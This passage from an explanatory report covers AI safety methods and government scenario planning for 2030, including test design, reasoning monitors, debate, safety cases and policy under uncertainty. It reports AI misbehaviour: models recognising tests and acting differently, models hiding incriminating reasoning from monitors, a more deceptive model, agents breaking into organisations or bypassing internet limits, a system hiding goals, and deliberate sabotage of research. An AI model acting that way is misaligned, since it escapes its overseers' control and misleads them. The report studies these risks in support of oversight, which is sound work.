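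Average scores across many tasks support the assumption fairly well. In one analysis that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted models' overall scores on large collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks jump more, but they rarely rise from chance level to above 90% in one step.

GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason for caution, although success at one set of games doesn't demonstrate general ability. A different harness then raised the score much further without any change to the model, a problem that Shah and colleagues anticipated. If users find a better way to use a model that is already on sale, they gain abilities that nobody tested for safety.

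Astra also weakens a reason Shah and colleagues gave for postponing work on the risk that a model's aims might drift as it learns during use. They thought models learned too little during use for this to matter yet, and that much stronger reasoning during use might require a new design. Astra now learns unfamiliar games faster than most people. According to Fortune (2026), it also has an unusual design called a "looped Transformer", which passes information through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. Astra still counts as today's kind of AI, but drifting aims may no longer be a problem to postpone.

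### Tests for dangerous abilities

To test for a dangerous ability, researchers first work out how somebody could cause severe harm with an AI's help. They then decide what level of ability would make this possible and measure the model on safer substitute tasks. For instance, they can check whether a model helps amateurs answer exam questions about the relevant biology, instead of asking them to build a biological weapon. Developers set the warning threshold some way below the dangerous level so they have time to prepare safeguards.

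A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. Shah and colleagues mention a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised a model's performance as much as 20-fold, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason in writing.

Testers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In one experimental training run in 2025, the share of cases in which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in about 4% of them (0.794 × 5%), a slight underestimate. If it recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate. The upward trend is therefore more worrying than the 2025 level. The average recognition rate can also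 mislead, because tests of extreme behaviour tend to look contrived and may be the easiest for a model to recognise.

Tests can also fail simply because nobody thought of the right situation. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during badly configured exercises, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or goes out of bounds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience in July. Staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and based new tests on those failures.

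These companies found the gaps through use, which is tolerable for small harms but not for the severe ones that Shah and colleagues want to prevent. But tests sometimes catch problems before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, which was one reason the company never released it.

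### Reading a model's written reasoning

A person or another AI can read the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers, to look for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a task. This method assumes that the text reflects how the model decides.

A model's written reasoning doesn't have to be a perfect record to be useful. Most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit ones. If a model likewise needs to write to work out a complicated plan, the plan will appear in the text, even if simpler decisions don't. Shah and colleagues expect this reasoning to be fairly readable by default because models learn from human writing, but they warn that this could change if models perform better when they reason without words.

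Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Evidence from 2026 supports both descriptions. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a March study in which OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, which suggested that they had little control over what they revealed. Six months later, Astra had much more control over its reasoning text, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast.

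OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra confirms that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to avoid detection, which it sometimes did. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

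OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But a drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has become less effective. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases. If they flagged Astra 40 times, Astra might have misbehaved 50 times if the detection rate stayed at 80%, or 80 times if it fell to 50%. Monitors can also see a model's actions, which limits the problem, and Astra did better on other alignment tests too.

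Several experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take its design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, which would resemble the "neuralese" in AI 2027. Astra still reasons in text, so developers have not lost the ability to read a model's reasoning, but they would be unwise to depend on it for the next few generations of models.

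### AI that helps people check AI

If AI becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, they will need help to judge its work. Shah and colleagues call this help "amplified oversight". They favour a version called debate, in which two copies of a model look for faults in each other's answers and a person decides which copy is right.

The method assumes that checking work stays easier than doing it. A lawyer who reads 20 pages an hour would need 150 hours to review a 3,000-page contract written by an AI. If a second AI flags ten suspicious passages and each takes 15 minutes to judge, she needs two and a half hours. But she sees only the faults that the second AI reports, and if it is a copy of the first, both may overlook the same ones.

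A debater can also hide an error by splitting a false claim into many steps. If there are 100 steps and neither side knows which one is wrong, an honest opponent that challenges one at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Researchers don't yet know whether better debate rules can solve this problem.

The experiments that Shah and colleagues review, which end in early 2025, give a mixed picture:

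- People who reviewed computer code found more bugs with an AI critic than without one.
- Two early studies of debates between people found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.
- A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 took their place.
- Training AI debaters by having them argue against themselves improved a judge's accuracy by about 4%.
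- When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did no significantly better than simply asking the judge.

Much of this research tested how well judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read in full. This poorly imitates the gap between a person and a superhuman AI, which might also reason and persuade better than the person. The models were weak by today's standards, so newer ones might debate better. The results justify using AI critics for work such as code, where a person can confirm a fault once the critic points it out, but they don't yet justify relying on debate to supervise AI far more capable than its judges.

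Companies already use a simpler form of AI oversight to monitor their agents. According to Help Net Security, an automatic check at OpenAI examines every small piece of text a model produces, using little computing power, and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI aims for the investigators to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff should stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. If OpenAI meets these targets, it will react far faster than it did to the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which seems reasonable for the most capable models.

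### Automated safety research

If AI speeds up AI research, human safety researchers working at their old pace will fall behind. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to eventually take over most of the intellectual work of safety research, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. This works only if the current generation is aligned, because a misaligned one could deliberately do the research badly, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. People would also need to be able to verify the results.

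In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher, trying to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery, by changing their training. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between a model's original score and a perfect one. It reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60% honest, for example, Claude's method would have raised that to 94% and the human method to 68%.

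Anthropic took sensible precautions against a method that only taught models to pass the test. Claude improved all ten scores without making the models less capable. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude repeatedly tested and revised its methods, so part of its advantage over people may have come from making more attempts.

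This is strong evidence that AI can do safety research when a reliable score exists. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied fell short. Some of the most important safety questions are open-ended, such as whether a model that behaves perfectly is doing so only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave, which no test score can settle if the model can recognise the tests.

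### Safety cases before training

Each of these methods can fail, so developers need a way to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Engineers in other safety-critical industries write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a safety case for AI could make about misalignment:

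- Inability: the AI couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- Control: people would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.
- Incentives: the training gave the AI no reason to pursue the wrong aims.
- Understanding: researchers know the AI's inner workings well enough to certify it.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support, but it stops being true as AI improves. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so a safety argument for Astra can't rely on it being incapable of a serious cyberattack. Shah and colleagues consider an argument from understanding still a long way off. For now, developers have to rely mostly on control, and on whatever evidence they have about the aims their AI learned in training.

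On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case usually concerns a finished product, so requiring one before training is a significant change. There is good reason for it if AI can do harm inside the company that builds it, as in AI 2027 and the Hugging Face attack, but much less if the risks begin with deployment.

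卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the document would have to cover how training discourages misalignment and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the training team would then write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument. Every senior reviewer would have a veto, and training would stop automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert. The company would also have to be ready to pause training if somebody discovered a problem that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw.

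thezvi isn't sure this would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice. One weakness is that the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever they use it. By November the company had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on containment and gives models in training no live internet access.

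### Methods that suit most of the cases

| Method | Cases it suits best | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | All seven | Patchwork AGI, unless researchers test whole groups of agents |
| Limits on access and monitoring of actions | Every case with agents | Scientist AI, which takes no actions |
| Reading written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra, early AI 2027, possibly Amodei's geniuses | Any system that reasons without text |
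| AI help with checking | AI 2027, Amodei's geniuses, Scientist AI as a guardrail, the step to superintelligence | Patchwork AGI, if nobody can see the whole network |
| Automated safety research | AI 2027, the step to superintelligence | Normal technology, where people have more time |
| Safety cases | Every case in which one organisation controls the system | Patchwork AGI, which has no single owner |

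Testing AI systems' abilities and limiting access to them are the safest choices, because both are useful whether AGI comes early or late and neither requires understanding how the AI works internally. Automated safety research is much more valuable if progress accelerates sharply, but it could still save money if progress doesn't. Rules for agent markets address only the patchwork scenario, in which AGI emerges from many interacting agents. Training a predictor without goals makes sense mainly for those who share Bengio's doubts about agents.

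The patchwork is the worst fit for Google DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their defence against misuse could fail if dangerous abilities came from combining several parts that are easy to copy, because an attacker could rebuild a protected part without its safeguards. Testing agents one at a time could also miss misalignment that appears only in groups. In one study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

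If change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, research that takes longer becomes more attractive, such as mathematical proofs of safety or a proper theory of how AI systems learn. Shah and colleagues leave such work out of their plan because it might not be ready by 2030, but they still think it deserves investment.

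## How governments choose policy across several AI futures

A government may need years to pass a law, train inspectors or rebuild a benefits system, while an AI company can revise its safety plan within weeks. Governments therefore have to choose many policies before they know how fast AI will advance. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible versions of the world in 2030 so that British departments can test their plans against them. The office, which advises the British government on science, wrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry.

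### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The method comes from an earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The office consulted more than 70 experts in 2023 and began with five "critical uncertainties", very important factors that nobody can predict with confidence. These were AI's capability, who controls it and has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and relations between states. For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations (2^5).

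The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations containing two that could not coexist. For example, if the team decided that very weak AI could not also be in use almost everywhere, that would remove eight (2^3) of the 32 combinations, because each of the other three factors has two possible outcomes. This process left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

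The method makes planners consider combinations they might not have thought of, such as safe AI in a world of hostile states. But experts decide which pairs are impossible, so if they share a blind spot, they could rule out a future that later happens. They also voted for variety when choosing the five scenarios, so giving each one a 20% chance would be a mistake.

The 2026 set of scenarios has six uncertain factors. It separates job losses from adoption, since a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. Six factors with two values each would give 64 combinations, but most of the new scenarios are reworked versions of the old ones. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest plausible level for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026.

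The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It assumes that the British government makes no policy response, although other governments do act. This assumption lets a department add its own policy to each scenario and see what changes. It also makes the scenarios bleaker than the likely future, because it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, as the office acknowledged in its earlier set.

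### What AI can do on each path

The five scenarios share three paths for AI's capability.

| | Slowdown | Continuation | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Length of tasks, in human working time | Days, in fields such as software | A month or longer | Any length |
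| Learning after release | Basic | Stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
| AI research | AI speeds it up | AI automates much of it, with diminishing returns | AI automates it and improves rapidly |
| Robots | Repetitive work in controlled settings | Some work in everyday settings | Complex work in many industries |

On the usual definition, AI reaches AGI on the second and third paths. Even the slowdown is a large change, since AI writes nearly all code, though people remain better at setting goals, negotiating and open-ended work. The systems of late 2026 don't match any one path exactly. Their mathematical results resemble the continuation path, where AI far outperforms experts in mathematics, but GPT-6 Astra can't keep what it learns, a weakness that persists in the slowdown.

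### Same AI, different countries

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slower AI progress is not necessarily safer. AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but the risks differ. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition limit what organisations let AI do, so it adds little to growth, and defences against cyberattacks generally keep up. In Open Frontier, businesses turn to cheap models that anyone can download and modify. The economic benefits spread more widely, and countries depend less on the United States. But users can also remove the safeguards. Criminals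 automate cyberattacks lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share the same level of AI capability. In the first, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, wages rise and unemployment stays stable. In the second, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Britain's economic growth falls even though productivity rises, because people who lose their jobs spend less and much of the profit goes to two American companies. A minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 therefore could not predict from that alone whether unemployment would rise.

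The Take-Off scenario resembles AI 2027. Automated AI research leads to rapid improvement, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system hides goals it acquired during training. By 2030, that system controls critical systems. The American government and its leading AI companies decide who may use the best models, and Britain gets limited access several months late.

The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises. A department can choose the future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, test a policy in all five scenarios, or add a shock and see what fails. Better cyber defences for hospitals, for example, would be useful in all five scenarios because AI-assisted attacks occur in each. A scheme to train thousands of junior programmers would do badly in most of them, because firms hire fewer beginners even in the Slow Burn scenario.

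The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed AI would be very capable. This is risky because it leaves out the futures in which plans that rely on AI are most likely to fail. For example, a decision to train fewer radiologists might work in all three scenarios but leave hospitals short of staff in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

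### What changed after 2023

Augmented Growth is the only entirely new scenario. The 2023 team left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Including one makes the new set more useful, because departments can now ask which policies might spoil a good outcome as well as which might prevent a bad one.

The other four scenarios have close predecessors:

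- "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, which allows for companies finding new uses for existing models even if the models improve slowly.
- "AI 'Wild West'" became Open Frontier, with more attention to the benefits of models that anyone can download. Its capability score fell from 3 to 1.
- "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy. Its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because AI can't replace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it.
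- "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" became Take-Off and absorbed parts of another scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI". Its safety score fell from 4 to 1. The 2023 version described a system that might be too general for anyone to test fully, whereas the new one has hidden goals.

The capability scores in the two sets are hard to compare because the scale shifts as the technology advances. Open Frontier's lower score means that progress slows from its 2026 level, not that its AI is weaker than the AI the 2023 team imagined.

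### The OECD's four paths

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possible paths for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They judge all four plausible but give no probabilities. The task lengths in the table are for mid-2030 and assume that AI succeeds more than half the time.

| Path | Software tasks | Finding one's way around websites | What people still provide | Historical comparison |
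|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Detailed instructions, context and checking | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 1 hour | Well-defined tasks and review of important decisions | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 14 days | General direction and limits | Growth in the power of computer chips |
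| Progress accelerates | More than a month | More than a month | Collaboration where necessary | Falling cost of DNA sequencing after 2000 |

Hobbs and colleagues extended past trends to get these figures. On the slowing path, each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the one before, while on the accelerating path each takes 10% less time. These small differences compound over several years. Suppose AI could do two-hour tasks in mid-2025 and the first doubling took seven months. Five years later, it could do tasks of about 58 hours on the slowing path, 760 hours if the doubling time stayed constant, and more than 700,000 hours (over 350 working years) on the accelerating path. No one can yet tell from measurements which path AI is on, so it is reasonable not to assign them probabilities.

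At least in software, AI has already exceeded what the stalling path allowed for 2030. The analysis used information up to October 2025 and appeared in February 2026. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the best model could by then complete software tasks of about 12 hours, three times the length that path allowed. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The British set has no equivalent path, because even its lowest capability score assumes substantial improvement.

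Hobbs and colleagues also score AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including social interaction, creativity and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on each. On the accelerating path they reach 5 on seven abilities but only 4 on the two that concern robots and physical objects. The OECD paper treats AGI as a further variant with 5 on all nine. This definition is stricter than the one Morris and colleagues use, which requires no physical skills.

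Another variant, "Forgetful AI", looks familiar. Its systems are creative and can carry out long tasks, but tend to fail when they must permanently learn something that was not in their training data. Hobbs and colleagues place it on the path where progress continues, so an inability to learn on the job would not necessarily mean progress had slowed.

The nine technical experts the OECD interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the path where progress slows or the one where it continues, though all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The OECD's paths resemble the British scenarios, but this is only weak confirmation of either, because the AI Security Institute helped write the British scenarios and one of its staff was among the nine experts.

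The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives politics a larger role. Three of its five scenarios are an arms race, dominance by large AI companies, and diplomacy. The other two are a plateau and a take-off.

### Acting too early or too late

Once a government has its scenarios, it still has to choose. Sarma and colleagues advise it to start by comparing the costs of bad timing. (The companies whose language models drafted most of their text have an interest in AI policy, which is a reason to judge the advice by its arguments.)

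If a government acts too late, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials may have to write rules in a crisis. If it acts too early, it may burden start-ups more than large firms, obstruct openly available models and weaken the AI tools that defend computer networks. The harms of acting early are easier to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. People can also misuse fear of a catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

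Sarma and colleagues therefore sort policies by how much they depend on the date of AGI.

| Policy | Examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Technical experts in government, independent tests of AI, international forums | Now |
| Research and competitiveness | Research funding, training, computing infrastructure | Continuously |
| Security | Safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons | When a system shows the ability, before its release |
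| Employment | Unemployment insurance, retraining, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs | Build the systems now and expand them when jobs are affected |
| Dependent on one timeline | Strict safety rules that assume AGI is near, or a wait-and-see approach that assumes it isn't | Only with regular reviews of the assumption |

The employment row is the hardest in practice, because the law, budget and training centres take years to arrange. If AI replaced workers in many occupations at once, retraining might not help much, because there might not be enough comparable jobs for them to move into.

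### Triggers that are hard to read

Governments also need to know when to reconsider a plan that assumes AGI is far off. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so when AI completes several-week software projects alone or automates more than half of AI research, but both triggers are hard to apply.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall above or below the software trigger, depending on whether cheating counts as success. The share of research that Anthropic says Claude leads would pass 50% in about February 2027 if it kept rising as fast as it did between February and August, but work that an AI leads under supervision is not fully automated.

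Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would trigger a policy automatically, and these examples show why. A government that had promised to restrict AI once it could complete projects lasting several weeks might now be arguing about what counts as cheating. Sarma and colleagues also point out that AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

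That history also suggests the opposite danger, that officials can explain away every milestone if none requires a response. A sensible compromise would be to make the review automatic, but not the policy. A law could require a named agency to publish its assessment within, say, 60 days of a trigger, and require ministers to respond to it.

### Three policies and three futures

In this invented example, a government can choose to wait, prepare (by hiring experts, testing models and strengthening defences) or restrict the development of powerful AI now. The numbers stand for the overall benefit or harm to the country.

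| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| Prepare | 8 | 6 | −30 |
| Restrict now | 0 | 2 | −10 |

Suppose ministers think the three futures have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The expected value of a policy is the average of its results, weighted by these probabilities:

- Wait: 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × (−100) = −3.4
- Prepare: 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × (−30) = 3.4
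- Restrict now: 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.2

On this basis, the government should prepare. If it has no probabilities it trusts, it could instead compare policies by regret, which is the difference between a policy's result and the best result any policy achieves in the same future. In a take-off, waiting has a regret of 90, because it leads to −100 while restricting, the best policy in that future, leads to −10.

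| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Restrict now | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

A government that wants to minimize its worst regret should restrict AI now. But if ministers consider a take-off impossible and give the other two futures probabilities of 55% and 45%, waiting has the highest expected value at 7.3, compared with 7.1 for preparing and 0.9 for restricting.

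The same table can support any of the three policies. Two governments could agree on every number in it and still choose differently if one uses probabilities and the other tries to avoid the worst regret. People often argue about AI policy as if they disagreed only about facts, when they also disagree about which of these rules to follow.

The case for waiting is also very fragile. If the other two futures keep their 55:45 ratio, preparing becomes better than waiting once the probability of a take-off exceeds about 0.3%, and it remains the best choice until that probability reaches about 24%, when restricting becomes better. Someone who puts the chance of a take-off at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% would therefore both choose to prepare. This is the best argument for the approach that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

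Minimising regret has a different weakness. It ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely future has as much influence as a likely one. Without the take-off column, waiting and preparing would tie with a worst regret of 2, and restricting would come last. Whoever chooses the scenarios could therefore decide the policy. The result also depends on restriction doing little harm when progress is slow, and governments find the harm of acting too early hard to measure. If restriction's value in that future were below −10 instead of 0, its worst regret would be more than 20 and preparing would win.

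If ministers always learned which future was coming in time to choose the best policy for it, their expected value would be 6.4 (0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10)), compared with 3.4 for preparing. Monitoring AI research would therefore be worth up to three points, but only if it gave reliable warning while restrictions could still work.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI's decisions were the closest to restriction. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training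 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

These were serious steps for a company in a commercial race. But OpenAI responded to incidents that had already happened, and it alone decided when to start again. On 17 November, less than two months after the September pause, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Stopping after an incident is a reasonable policy while incidents do little damage. That policy would not work in Take-Off, where the leading system makes its misbehaviour look like a series of isolated faults.

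The American government chose a mild form of preparation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Outside audits would be useful in every British scenario. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it when competition was most intense and an audit would matter most. Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026, which is harder for companies to abandon, but one state can't set the rules for an international industry.

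The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to enforce rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. In July, however, a new law postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Whether the postponed rules arrive in time depends on how quickly AI advances. They would take effect before the sudden job losses that begin in 2029 in Transformation Economy, but after AI had already automated much remote work in AI 2027.

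By late November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases for training and Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Both were again company decisions. Amodei's proposed legal limit on using new models to build their successors would be much closer to the "restrict now" row. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour belong under preparation.

### Can official scenarios add to the hype?

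A scenario carries more authority in a government publication than on a blog, so Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint about grand promises that nobody can check applies more strongly to government scenarios. Investors might treat an official description of superhuman AI in 2029 as a sign that the government expects it, even if the document says otherwise.

Sarma and colleagues explain how such expectations can become self-fulfilling. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which speed up development and make the forecasts look right. Moore's law, the expectation that chips would keep improving at a steady rate, began as an observation and became a target that companies felt they had to meet. Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful when people need to coordinate, for instance on safety research, but are less useful when AI forecasters and developers belong to the same social circles and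 share the same errors.

The British set is open to some of this criticism. It says it makes no predictions, but its foreword says it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", which is a prediction. It has no scenario in which progress stalls, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is among the outside experts who reviewed it or gave advice. However, both of its slowdown scenarios include a fall in the value of AI companies, which someone promoting AI would be unlikely to include. The office also warns that METR's task lengths do not directly measure messier kinds of work or how quickly firms adopt AI.

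A plan that omits a take-off in effect gives it a probability of zero, so leaving out extreme scenarios would not make the exercise neutral. The office would do better to publish, with each scenario, the evidence that would make it drop that scenario. For example, the OECD's stalling path included a specific figure for software, so anyone can see that the figure was out of date within months. A vaguer description, such as "AI disappoints", could have fit almost any result.
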